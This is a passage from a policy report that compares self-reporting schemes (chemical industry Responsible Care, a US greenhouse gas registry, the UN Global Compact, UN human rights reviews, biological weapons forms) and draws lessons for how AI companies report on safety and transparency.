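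The Australian government also wants to make it a crime for a large company to fail to prevent modern slavery in its supply chains. *Strengthening Australia's legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) proposes that a company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps. The maximum fine could reach 10% of the company's annual turnover. The Business Council of Australia objected that criminal penalties put paperwork ahead of fixing the problem (Kelly, *Red tape*, 2026). Dinshaw and colleagues make nearly the same complaint about the present law, but they disagree with the council about the remedy because they think companies will go beyond paperwork only if the law requires them to act.

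The planned offence could make the yearly statements more detailed, since a company would want a record of the steps it had taken. It could also make companies more reluctant to announce future steps, because a prosecutor could point to any they had failed to take. The reporting penalties planned in both countries would apply to missing or incomplete statements, but not to a company's failure to take the steps it had announced.

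The Australian consultation closed on 25 September 2026, and its outcome was still unknown two months later, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Essential ESG* (2026). The law firm Linklaters reports early indications that the government wants to pass the reforms by 2027. Officials have proposed waiting a further 12 to 18 months before the criminal offence takes effect, so it probably won't apply before 2028.

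## Voluntary programmes on chemical safety, greenhouse gases and corporate responsibility

The researchers who counted broken promises in modern slavery statements had little evidence besides the statements. American chemical and power companies are easier to check because the law required them to report figures on their toxic releases or their fuel to the government. Researchers could therefore compare what companies did under a voluntary programme with a record the programme did not control. Few such records exist for AI companies. For a third programme, the UN Global Compact, researchers compared the human rights and environmental performance of members and non-members.

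### Responsible Care

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the ten years to 1990, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care to improve its members' safety and environmental record and, through it, their reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme.

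*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known test of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. It describes six codes with more than 100 management practices, which did not specify the results companies had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each year every member assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the Chemical Manufacturers Association. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

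Some scholars expected companies to improve without penalties, because they would learn from each other at meetings and feel embarrassed to lag behind. Others expected companies to join for the reputation and do little. King and Lenox call the second possibility a "smoke screen", because membership makes careful and careless companies look alike. Unravelling then fails, because a careless member gets the group's average reputation without disclosing anything about itself.

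To find out which side was right, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required factories above a certain size to report how much they release of each of several hundred toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Big factories release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so they also calculated:

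relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted for a factory of that size in that line of business and year

Their data cover 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. These tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, and they were dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business. They may have joined for the programme's advice or for protection from criticism, but we can't tell which from the data.

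### Who improved faster

From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members of similar size, type and starting performance. In the unadjusted figures, the two groups improved at almost exactly the same rate. The adjustment for starting performance matters a great deal because dirty firms generally improved faster than clean ones. Members were dirtier, so they should have improved faster than non-members.

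The finding is no longer significant under a stricter method, which compares each firm only with itself at other times and so relies on firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

King and Lenox's comparison with the years before the programme is stronger evidence. Until 1990, members of the association improved about as fast as other firms. Afterwards, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about two among members, and this difference remained significant under the stricter method. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have improved faster because the programme drew critics' attention to them.

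The inventory is an imperfect check because companies estimate their own releases. A firm that reports carefully can appear to pollute more than a careless one, and members may have reported more carefully than non-members. The statistical models also accounted for only a small part of the difference in improvement between firms.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, nevertheless fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have reported falling pollution year after year. Such reports would have answered the question, contained a new figure each time and matched the outside record. But they would have misled anyone who took them as evidence that Responsible Care worked, since firms outside the programme were improving at least as fast. AI companies' reports of better safeguards need the same caution, because tools and knowledge improve for every developer.

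### Later studies and outside certification

A firm that expects trouble over its pollution may be more likely to join a programme like this, which makes members hard to compare with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 factories from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at a given factory, such as the characteristics of the firm's other factories. If firms that joined because of these influences then polluted less, the reduction could be attributed to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead found that members' factories polluted more than comparable factories owned by non-members.

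The same two researchers reached a more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 factories over the same years and found that membership improved safety. This time their instrument was the regulatory pressure on a firm over pollution, which they assumed would affect its decision to join but not its accidents. But a firm under such pressure might also overhaul its safety procedures, and the estimated effect of Responsible Care would then include some of that improvement.

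Both results can be right. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so the company has good reason to use the programme's advice on preventing one. Pollution mostly harms other people, so the company has less reason to act on advice about reducing it. If this explanation is correct, a voluntary programme helps most where companies already want to improve but don't know how, and readers have more reason to trust its members' reports on those subjects than on others.

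The industry argued that critics were judging an outdated version of the programme. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In 2005 the programme made independent certification compulsory for every participant, a change that *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* calls "major" and "structural".

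The objection is partly fair, because the pollution data in the two main studies end in 1996 and 2001 and so do not cover the certified programme. But an outside auditor confirms only that a company has a management system and follows it. The company may still have set itself easy targets. The old codes had the same weakness, because each company chose how much pollution to cut.

### The greenhouse gas registry

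Power companies had even more freedom in what they reported to the US Department of Energy. Under section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992, the department kept a public registry in which companies could record cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Companies that reported could gain recognition from customers, shareholders and officials, and many also hoped that a future climate law would reward early cuts with credits.

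The rules let a company report on the whole business or only on projects it selected. It could measure reductions against its past emissions or against an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted, and it could report a reduction in emissions per unit of electricity instead of in total emissions. According to Thomas Lyon's slides in EPA's workshop record, *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011), even a report on the whole business could be just the sum of selected projects.

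Suppose a power company emits 50 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. It improves an old coal plant and builds a new gas plant to meet growing demand.

| What the company does | Effect on its emissions | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Improves an old coal plant | Down 2 million tons | A cut of 2 million tons |
| Builds a gas plant that emits 6 million tons | Up 6 million tons | A cut of 6 million tons, because a coal plant would have emitted 12 million |
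| Total | Up 4 million tons, from 50 to 54 million | A cut of 8 million tons |

The rules allow every entry in the last column. The first cut is real. The second may be too, if the company would otherwise have built the coal plant, but nobody outside the company can check whether it would have. If the company's output grew from 50 to 60 million megawatt-hours, it could also report that emissions per megawatt-hour had fallen by 10%.

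Real companies did much the same. According to NRDC's *Reported "Reductions," Rising Emissions* (2001), the owner of Florida Power and Light reported cuts of 18.3 million tons for 1999, although its emissions had grown by 24.9 million tons since 1990. It too assumed that it would otherwise have built coal plants instead of gas ones. Across the industry, 70% of the cuts reported for 1999 came from running nuclear plants, which companies already had good reason to run as much as possible. Another 10% came from work the companies themselves described as routine maintenance.

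NRDC, the Natural Resources Defense Council, campaigns for binding limits on emissions and chose examples that supported its case. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, made a more systematic comparison, covering 98 investor-owned power companies from 1995 to 2003. The companies had to give federal regulators detailed figures on their fuel use. Because burning a ton of coal or gas releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, Kim and Lyon could use these figures to calculate each company's emissions without relying on the registry.

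As a group, the participants reported cuts even though their emissions rose, while non-participants' emissions fell. In an early version of the study, emissions rose at about 60% of the participants, according to Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE’s voluntary climate registry program*. The other 40% or so presumably had genuine cuts to report, but readers could not have identified them from the registry alone.

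When Kim and Lyon compared participants with similar companies outside the registry, they found that taking part had no significant effect on emissions per unit of electricity. A simple comparison with all non-participants can't show that taking part made companies pollute more, because non-participants were much smaller, with about 30% of the participants' revenue, and already emitted less per unit. Companies were less likely to join where environmental groups were strong. Kim and Lyon infer that these groups saw the registry as greenwash, meaning that companies publicised their good results and kept quiet about the rest. At the workshop, Lyon said the worst outcome would be for a government to conclude from the reports that industry had already acted and that it didn't need to act itself.

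### Promised cuts and a stricter form

Many of the same companies had signed agreements under the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme that the department started in 1993. The industry's goal was to bring emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000. By 1999, companies had signed 124 agreements, and they could withdraw without penalty. NRDC reviewed more than a quarter of the agreements, including those of the companies that had reported the largest cuts. It found only four companies that had promised to bring their own total emissions down to the 1990 level or below.

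| Company | Promise for 2000 | What the registry showed |
|---|---|---|
| Sacramento Municipal Utility District | 30% below its 1990 level | 21% below by 1999 |
| Cinergy | Back to its 1990 level | 40% above in 1998, then no emissions figures for 1999 |
| Niagara Mohawk | No higher than its 1990 level | A fall, because the company had sold its power plants |
| Salt River Project | No higher than its 1990 level | No company-wide figures |

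Cinergy left out figures that it had supplied a year earlier and that had looked bad, which is the kind of omission that should worry readers most. Niagara Mohawk's filing openly attributed the fall in its emissions to the restructuring of New York's electricity market. The emissions had moved to the plants' new owners.

In 2006 the department tightened the rules to require companies to report on their whole business. It explained that nobody can judge the significance of a company's cuts without knowing its total emissions. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned power companies, argued that reporting did not need to cover the whole company, even for companies that wanted tradable credits.

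The department's reasoning applies to AI reports that let a company choose its own scope. If a developer describes in detail how it tested one model for dangerous capabilities, readers learn something about that model. But they can't tell how typical that testing was unless the company also says how many models it released or used internally, and how many of those it tested the same way. Reporting these numbers would take one line and reveal no secrets about the tests.

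### The UN Global Compact

The chemical association never expelled a member for failing to follow its programme, but the United Nations has removed thousands of companies from its Global Compact, mostly for failing to report. Companies that join the Compact, which the UN launched in 2000, promise to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. They also promise to publish a yearly account of what they have done about these principles, called a Communication on Progress. If a company misses the deadline, the Compact marks it as "non-communicating" on its public list, and removes it if it still does not report. In 2017 the UN also excluded tobacco companies because of their line of business.

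The Compact's list therefore shows which companies have stopped reporting, while readers of the OECD's list have to work this out for themselves. The threat of removal also gives companies a reason to keep filing. But the Compact does not verify what they file, so the threat does not ensure that the reports are accurate.

If a place on the list is worth 100 to a company, a bare report costs 5 and a thorough one costs 40, the company gains 95 from the bare report and 60 from the thorough one, so it files the bare one. If the place is worth 1,000, the gains rise to 995 and 960, and the bare report is still better by 35. A harsher penalty for not reporting therefore gives companies more reason to file a report, but no more reason to make it thorough. Only a reward for better reports, or a penalty for poor ones, would reduce the bare report's advantage.

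Readers also learn little from removals about the companies that remain. Some companies that the Compact removed may have behaved well but lacked the staff to write a report, while a large company with poor practices can easily pay someone to write one every year.

Berliner and Prakash (2015) studied about 3,000 American companies between 2000 and 2010 in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, named for companies' use of the UN's blue flag to improve their image. The study found that members of the UN Global Compact did worse than non-members on the more costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on superficial ones. The modern slavery statements showed a similar pattern.

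The study is weaker evidence than the two American pollution studies because performance on human rights is harder to measure than the tons of coal a power station burns, and a company that publishes more about its conduct gives assessors more to praise and to criticise. American companies were also a minority of the Compact's members, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, the study does not support the idea that the duty to report was enough to improve companies' conduct.

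### Programmes that reduced pollution

Some programmes with little power to require particular results have worked better. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those under these laws with others, and found a measurable improvement in the environmental performance of those under the laws. The factories set their own goals, as they did under Responsible Care, but participation was mandatory, so poor performers could not join for the sake of appearances and good ones could not stay out.

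One outcome in that study was the number of chemicals a factory reported to the inventory. A factory that reports fewer chemicals may have stopped using some of them, or its use may only have fallen below the reporting threshold. The study also measured the quantities released and the steps factories took to prevent pollution, so it depends less on this count.

In a related study presented at the EPA workshop, Linda Bui of Brandeis University estimated that federal and state pollution-prevention programmes cut factories' toxic releases by 3 to 9% over time. Programmes offering technical help and education were associated with the largest cuts, while penalties for failing to report mattered only for some kinds of release. These results fit the explanation for why Responsible Care seemed to help with accidents, since advice is most useful to a company that wants to follow it. Bui also found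 that the programmes became less effective over the years, perhaps because factories had made the easy improvements first.

Ann Wolverton, an EPA economist, raised other possible explanations, including changes in how companies estimated their releases and threats of regulation that came and went. Bui acknowledged that the programmes might have changed what factories reported as well as what they released. This study also uses the inventory as its outside record, but the inventory depends on the companies' own estimates.

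King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the American nuclear industry, which they think may have succeeded because a federal regulator could punish companies that shirked. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Companies therefore knew that a bad internal report could reach a regulator with the power to act on it.

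The institute's work was also easier because it dealt with few companies and regulation limited competition between them. A company that spent more on safety therefore did not risk losing customers to one that spent less. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, but they compete much harder than the power companies did.

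## Government reports on human rights and biological weapons

United Nations committees review governments' reports on human rights. Unlike the inspectors of American nuclear plants, they have no regulator to back them up, and they can do little to a government that reports late, badly or not at all. But they question its officials in public and follow up on their criticisms in the next round. Governments also fill in a yearly form under the treaty that bans biological weapons, but no committee questions them about it. Comparing the two schemes gives some idea of what questioning and follow-up add to a self-report.

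### One round of a human rights review

The UN has nine main human rights treaties, each with its own committee of independent experts. Under the Convention against Torture, a government owes its first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years. A round usually has five steps:

1. The government reports on its laws and practices, and the UN publishes the report.
2. The committee sends the government a list of issues, meaning written questions. Under a newer, simplified procedure, the committee sends the list first and the government's answers serve as its report.
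3. Government officials answer the committee's questions at a public meeting, normally in Geneva.
4. The committee publishes its conclusions, with recommendations that most legal commentators consider non-binding.
5. The government responds to the recommendations in its next report. Committees may ask for an earlier answer on urgent ones.

Campaigning groups can send the committees their own accounts, known as shadow reports, which committee members use to challenge the government's report. For example, after Ecuador reported to the torture committee in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that conflicted with the official account. The committee included the discrepancies in its conclusions (Creamer and Simmons, 2020, *The Proof is in the Process*).

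Public questioning also exposes evasive answers. In October 2016 Olivier de Frouville, a member of the Human Rights Committee, began a session with Colombia by criticising the "vagueness and evasiveness" of its delegation's replies, and his remark is in the published record. Under the Hiroshima process, the OECD publishes companies' replies without comment.

During the Cold War the Human Rights Committee rarely criticised a government openly. Some committees became confrontational around 2000, but by the early 2010s most discussions were more technical. Creamer and Simmons favour a respectful tone because they think officials are more likely to accept advice from experts who don't accuse them. They also advise against grading governments, because efforts to avoid low marks could interfere with persuasion. Companies in the Hiroshima process raised a similar objection to scores.

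### How candid the reports became

Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, scored all 313 reports that governments had sent to the torture committee by January 2012.

| What they scored | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and policies | 0–2 | Only good news | Systematic admission of shortcomings, with changes under way or planned |
| Actual practice, such as prison conditions | 0–3 | No information | Systematic admission of shortcomings, with proposed remedies |
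| Data | 0–1 | No relevant statistics | At least one relevant set of statistics |
| Response to the committee's last recommendations | 0–3 | Ignores them or mentions them in passing | Concrete steps on most of them |

A government's first report has no earlier recommendations to respond to, so it could earn up to 6 points, while later reports could earn up to 9. Reports earned an average of 3.3 of the 6 points available to all of them. Later reports earned an average of 1.6 of the 3 points for responding to the committee.

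The scores measure candour, not accuracy. A government that admits to bad prisons and plans to improve them scores higher than one that reports only good news, even if the first government leaves out worse abuses. The scores also only partly test whether a report contains anything new, because a government could earn points for reforms still under way from the previous round.

Scores rose over the years, and countries' later reports scored higher than their first ones. Part of the difference between first and later reports comes from the scale, which offers more points for a second report than for a first. A government that earned half the available points each time would score 3 on its first report and 4.5 on its second.

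Another part of the rise in the average score may come from governments that stopped reporting. Suppose that 40 candid governments always score 6 and 60 evasive ones always score 3. If all of them report, the average is 4.2. If 50 of the evasive governments then stop reporting, the average rises to 5.4, although no government has become more candid. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge this possibility and add that governments may simply have learned what the committee wanted to hear.

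First reports are a useful check because changes in their scores can't be explained by the scale or by countries dropping out after an earlier round. First reports from about the ten years before 2012 scored considerably higher than those from the early years. Governments may have learned from other countries' reports and reviews. The UN issued clearer guidelines in 2004, but scores had already improved noticeably in the ten years before that. But countries that joined the treaty late may have differed from those that joined at the start.

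Creamer and Simmons' 2020 article extended the scoring to the treaties on civil and political rights, women's rights and children's rights, with data up to 2014. It gave each score as a share of the maximum, which removes the problem with the scale. Reports generally became more candid under all four treaties, although those on children's rights and on civil and political rights were partial exceptions in the later years. Governments also supplied more figures. In 1990, fewer than one in ten reports on civil and political rights contained relevant statistics. The share rose between about 1995 and 2005 and then fluctuated. The journal first published the graphs of these trends with production errors, which it has since corrected online.

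The most direct evidence for follow-up is that governments increasingly addressed the committees' previous recommendations. They did so partly because the committees changed how they asked. The torture committee replaced vague expressions of concern with specific recommendations, which are easier to answer and harder to avoid. Under the simplified procedure, a government's report consists of answers to the committee's questions.

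Governments also responded more fully when their country had a national human rights institution, an independent public body that monitors rights at home. This held even after Creamer and Simmons controlled for lasting differences between countries. Such a body can supply the expertise for a good answer and press the government to give one, but Creamer and Simmons could not tell whether expertise or pressure mattered more.

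### Whether reporting reduced torture

More candid reports matter more if governments also change their behavior. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, argue that the review gives people in the reporting country information they can use to press their government. They conclude from the torture committee's records that the process made torture and inhumane treatment less pervasive. Their earlier study linked repeated reviews to less discrimination against women. In both cases the benefit came from taking part repeatedly, and in their 2020 article they call the effects modest but clearly detectable.

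It is hard to know how much reporting contributed to the improvement. A government that has just decided to stop torture may start reporting and retrain its police at the same time, and in a simple comparison, the effect of that decision would look like an effect of reporting. Creamer and Simmons used several statistical techniques to address such problems. They also note that governments that reported were initially no better at respecting rights than the others. This rules out the simplest objection, that only governments that already respected rights report, but a government's willingness to change is harder to measure than its record.

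New democracies were less likely than other countries to send the torture committee a report, but those that did were unusually candid and responsive. A new government has a good reason to describe its predecessor's abuses, and it may also be about to end them. Its candid report may therefore reflect reform that was already coming, as well as help bring reform about.

In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons looked for evidence of how a review meeting in Geneva could affect what happens in a country's police stations. One channel is domestic groups, and the number of shadow reports per government report grew under all four treaties, with the largest increases for civil and political rights and women's rights. Another channel is the press. In Latin America, newspaper coverage of reviews under the torture and women's treaties peaked in the year of the review and was still higher a year later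 than before the review. Many of the articles criticised the government or drew attention to the committee's recommendations.

Parliaments and courts have also used the committees' work. Argentine legislators cited the torture committee when they called for prison reform, and changes to a Mexican law on violence against women drew on recommendations from the women's committee. After 107 suspected gang members died in a Honduran prison, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered changes to the criminal law that three of the UN committees had recommended but could not enforce.

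Creamer and Simmons show that these channels exist and that activity in them grew, but they say they did not test whether each channel caused improvements. The evidence that officials learn from the reviews is weaker. Delegations often include police chiefs, judges and civil servants who could apply the advice at home, but an interview study that Creamer and Simmons cite found that officials in three wealthy democracies were generally unwilling to learn much from the process.

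### Missing reports and ritual answers

Governments owed the torture committee 506 reports between 1988 and January 2012, and sent 313. The committee let them combine another 23 with later reports or replace them with partial information. The other 170 never arrived. Only 19 reports came on time, and 65 were more than five years late. In June 2011, 30 of the treaty's 147 members had not yet sent even a first report, and Somalia's was 20 years overdue.

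The committee's ten experts could hardly have kept up if all 147 members of the treaty had reported on time, every four years, because they would have had about 37 reports a year to review. They had received an average of 13 a year since 1988, although the treaty had fewer members in the early years. Members of the UN committees are unpaid, and some reports wait more than a year for a response. The children's committee has stopped asking for early answers on urgent recommendations because it lacks the resources. Any scheme that promises to question everyone who submits a report needs enough staff to do it.

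Some of the reports that do arrive are of little use. Critics complain that governments, including that of the United States, quote laws at length instead of describing what happens in practice. They also accuse some committee members of asking superficial questions. By 2000, almost half of the members that governments had elected to the committees had been government employees. A review can then become a formality in which neither the government nor the committee pays much attention to prisoners.

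Governments may also tire of reporting, though Creamer and Simmons' work is inconsistent on this. In 2015 they found that governments that had joined more human rights treaties were no more likely to report on torture, and called this consistent with "reporting fatigue". In 2020 they wrote that joining more treaties made a government more likely to report, citing the 2015 study, which does not show this, and a newer one, which may. Their better argument against fatigue is that reports generally improved as governments submitted more of them, which would be odd if governments were tiring of the task.

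In the 2015 study, a government's odds of submitting a due report were 75% to 80% higher when the share of due reports submitted by other countries in its region was 10 percentage points higher. These figures come from converting the study's regression results into odds. Governments may copy their neighbours, or UN staff may have worked harder in some regions than in others. If governments do copy their neighbours, one that stops reporting makes it easier for the next to stop.

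### The yearly forms on biological activities

The 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but no inspectors check that countries comply. At a conference in 1986, its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion of each other. The forms they use, known as confidence-building measures, cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

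Many of these questions are more concrete than those in the human rights reviews. Another government can compare a laboratory's reported address and floor area with satellite images or the publications of the laboratory's scientists. The forms should therefore do well on the first and third tests.

*BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports low participation, doubts about whether the forms are complete and accurate, and a shortage of analysis. The convention had 190 members in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict and arms control. In most years since the exchange began, fewer than half of the members have sent a form. A missing form is hard to interpret, because a small country with no high-security laboratory may have seen no point in sending one, while a country with a large biodefence programme may have something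 it doesn't want to describe.

Outsiders can't read many of the forms that governments do send. The small BWC Implementation Support Unit collects the forms and lists which governments have submitted one, but a form becomes public only if the government agrees, according to the unit's *CBM Report Submissions*. No committee checks whether the forms answer the questions, match the previous year's or fit other evidence. Any government may ask another about its form, but nobody has the job of doing so.

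Governments can also declare that they have nothing new to report. Like the "No changes since last year" option in the survey of AI companies, this declaration is only as informative as the earlier answer. Because no one assessed that answer, a government can carry an omission forward for years without writing anything false in the current form.

Members have discussed these problems for more than a decade. They last revised the forms in 2011, an official from the support unit told a United Nations meeting in August 2025. In 2012 and 2013 they discussed how to get more governments to take part, and between 2018 and 2020 they again discussed the number and quality of the forms. In 2018 the unit introduced an electronic platform, paid for by voluntary contributions. The platform made the forms easier to submit and find, but its introduction did not make anyone responsible for assessing them.

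In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate covers transparency and verification and allows for legally binding measures, according to the text reproduced by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The group's chair circulated a draft in July 2025, according to CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings. The group discussed confidence-building again at its sixth session that August. But the members held no substantive discussions at their annual meetings in 2023 and 2024. The group also needs consensus, so a single government can hold up a change to the forms.

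### What follow-up seems to add

| | Human rights reports | Biological weapons forms |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A duty in the treaty | Decisions of the members' conferences |
| Frequency | Every few years | Every year |
| Publication | Always | Only if the government agrees |
| Questions about the answers | From a committee, in public | None as a matter of routine |
| Evidence from outsiders | Shadow reports | No regular place for it |
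| Next round | Government responds to earlier recommendations | Government may declare nothing new |

Governments became more candid and responsive in their torture reports, where reviewers return to old questions. The biological weapons forms get no such follow-up, and after almost four decades observers still doubt whether they are complete. This fits the view that follow-up improves self-reports. It also suggests that more frequent reporting can't replace follow-up, because the biological weapons forms are due every year and the torture reports only every four years.

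The comparison can't prove that follow-up keeps reports informative, because the schemes differ in other ways too. Biodefence is more secret than most of what the human rights treaties cover, and a full description of a laboratory's work could reveal weaknesses in a country's defences. Torture is secret too, but victims and their lawyers can contradict the official account. Human rights reports also have more readers, including campaigning groups and newspapers in many countries, while the biological weapons forms are read mostly by officials and specialists. And because the forms have no comparable scores, nobody can say whether they became better or worse.

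The children's committee may offer a cleaner test. It stopped following up on urgent recommendations between reports while other committees continued, so researchers could compare how governments responded before and after the change, using the other committees as a control. Creamer and Simmons' scores end in 2014, too early for this comparison.

Repeating a request is also not enough, as Australia's media regulator found when it asked platforms for the same measures in four successive reports. The UN committees also question officials in person and compare their answers with other evidence, and domestic groups can then use the exchange against the government. The studies can't separate the effects of these elements, so a reviewer who only sends reminders can't be expected to get the same results.

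Companies may also react differently from governments. Governments answer to voters, courts and parliaments, at least in democracies, and rarely leave a treaty. A company can leave a voluntary scheme much more easily, and its competitors would like to read its answers. But a company may be better able than a poor country to pay for a good report, and its customers and staff can pressure it.

Creamer and Simmons discuss one case that involves companies. A 2010 American law required firms to report each year whether certain minerals they used came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. The first reports were uninformative because companies typically claimed that they could not determine who controlled the mines. But some firms then began to trace their minerals, shared tracing systems replaced individual efforts, and outside auditors learned to certify sources as conflict-free.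 Having to report that they didn't know seems to have led some companies to find out. Because the law required them to report again, they could not avoid the question by withdrawing, as a company in a voluntary scheme can.

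## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets the AI schemes beside the older ones.

| Scheme | Who asks | Fixed form? | Does anyone check the content? | Are old questions followed up? | What a blank costs | Legal backstop | Did reports become more informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process | OECD, for the G7 | Yes, but rewritten after one round | Not the OECD | No | Nothing | None | Cannot be judged yet |
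| White House (2023) and Seoul commitments | Nobody | No | Outside researchers | Only by watchdogs and journalists | Criticism, if anyone notices | None of their own | Cannot be judged: no regular reports |
| Companies' safety frameworks | The companies themselves | No | Outside reviewers, at some companies | No | Criticism, if anyone notices | EU code (2025), California law (2026) | Mixed: vaguer promises, but Anthropic added risk reports |
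| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Academics | 100 indicators, mostly new in 2025 | For completeness, not truth | Within each round | A point | None | More in 2024, unclear in 2025 |
| AI Safety Index survey | Campaigning institute | Set questions | Partly, by a panel | Yes, by name | Possibly a lower grade | None | Cannot be judged |
| European disinformation code | European Commission and signatories | Since 2022 | Outside researchers | Informally | Nothing before July 2025 | Since July 2025 | More after 2022, unclear since |
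| Australian disinformation code | Industry association | No | Media regulator | Yes, in four reports | Criticism | None; a bill failed in 2024 | Slightly more |
| Modern slavery statements, Australia | Government | Six compulsory subjects | For completeness | Only by researchers | Possible naming | Statute without fines | Slightly more in the second year |
| Modern slavery statements, UK | Government | No | Not routinely | No | Nothing, since topics are optional | Statute without fines | Cannot be judged |
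| Responsible Care | Trade association | Six codes | Certifiers, since 2005 | No sign of it | Nothing in practice | None | Cannot be judged |
| US greenhouse gas registry | Department of Energy | Companies chose the scope until 2006 | Outside researchers | No | Nothing | None | Cannot be judged |
| UN Global Compact | United Nations | Fixed principles | No | Missing reports only | Removal, but only for filing nothing | None | Cannot be judged |
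| UN human rights reviews | Expert committees | Guidelines, then tailored questions | Yes, in public | Yes | Public criticism | Treaty duty without penalties | More |
| Biological weapons forms | Treaty members | Yes, since 2011 | No | No | Nothing | None for the forms | Cannot be judged |

Eight of the 14 schemes can't be judged, usually because nobody scored successive reports against the same standard. In all five that show some improvement, outsiders compared the reports with a list of expected answers. That pattern is partly circular, since improvement can only be found where somebody has scored the reports.

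Having a legal backstop correlates poorly with the last column. Australian platforms improved their data slightly after a bill to regulate them had failed, while European ones cut their commitments as their code gained legal weight. Even a direct legal duty may not be enough. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although four of the five summaries it assessed, mostly from small open-source teams, passed. Penalties could not apply until August 2026, so until then these companies faced about as few consequences for publishing nothing as they would have under a voluntary code.

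### Stale answers and changing questions

Australian modern slavery statements are the best-documented case of stale reporting, but researchers classed only about 8% of second statements as substantially recycled. Governments can declare "nothing new" on their biological weapons forms year after year, and nobody has counted how often something had in fact changed.

Other schemes changed their questions before readers could compare many rounds. The OECD rewrote the Hiroshima form after the first round. The 2025 transparency index has 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues carried over nine unchanged, adapted 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 new ones.

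Poor answers were one reason for the rewrite. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Researchers sensibly replace questions that draw empty answers, but this hides how stale the answers had become, because no one can then find out whether companies would have kept giving them.

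Some companies withdrew answers to index questions that had stayed much the same. AI21 Labs, for example, withdrew its figures on computing power. Only about half of the companies disclosed the stages of their training and the aim of each stage, fewer than in earlier editions, although newly scored companies may account for some of the drop.

Researchers can compare reports even when the form changes by scoring every report on their own scale. Creamer and Simmons did this for reports to the torture committee, and their scores remained comparable after the UN revised its guidelines.

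The evidence that schemes change their questions too soon is strong, because anyone can compare the old and new forms. There is little evidence that answers become less informative when the questions stay the same. The torture reports and the Australian statements, the two cases with the best measurements, both improved somewhat.

### Whether a repeated blank warns readers or spreads

Twitter submitted a nearly empty report under the European disinformation code a few months before leaving the code. Cinergy, one of the American power companies, stopped giving company-wide figures after a bad year. In hindsight, both omissions look like warnings. But two cases can't show how reliable such warnings are, because nobody has counted the companies that left similar gaps and then did nothing alarming.

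There is more evidence that blanks cluster among peers. Governments were more likely to report to the torture committee when their neighbours did, and the large platforms all dropped the same European commitment on data for researchers. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field tend to become alike as each tries to deal rationally with uncertainty. A company that is unsure how much to disclose can look at its competitors, and if none of them answers a question, the company risks little by skipping it too.

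The transparency index allows a rough test of this for AI companies. Of its 100 indicators, Anthropic satisfied 46 and OpenAI satisfied 35, including only two that Anthropic missed. Both companies therefore missed the same 52 indicators. If their misses were unrelated, they would have had about 35 in common.

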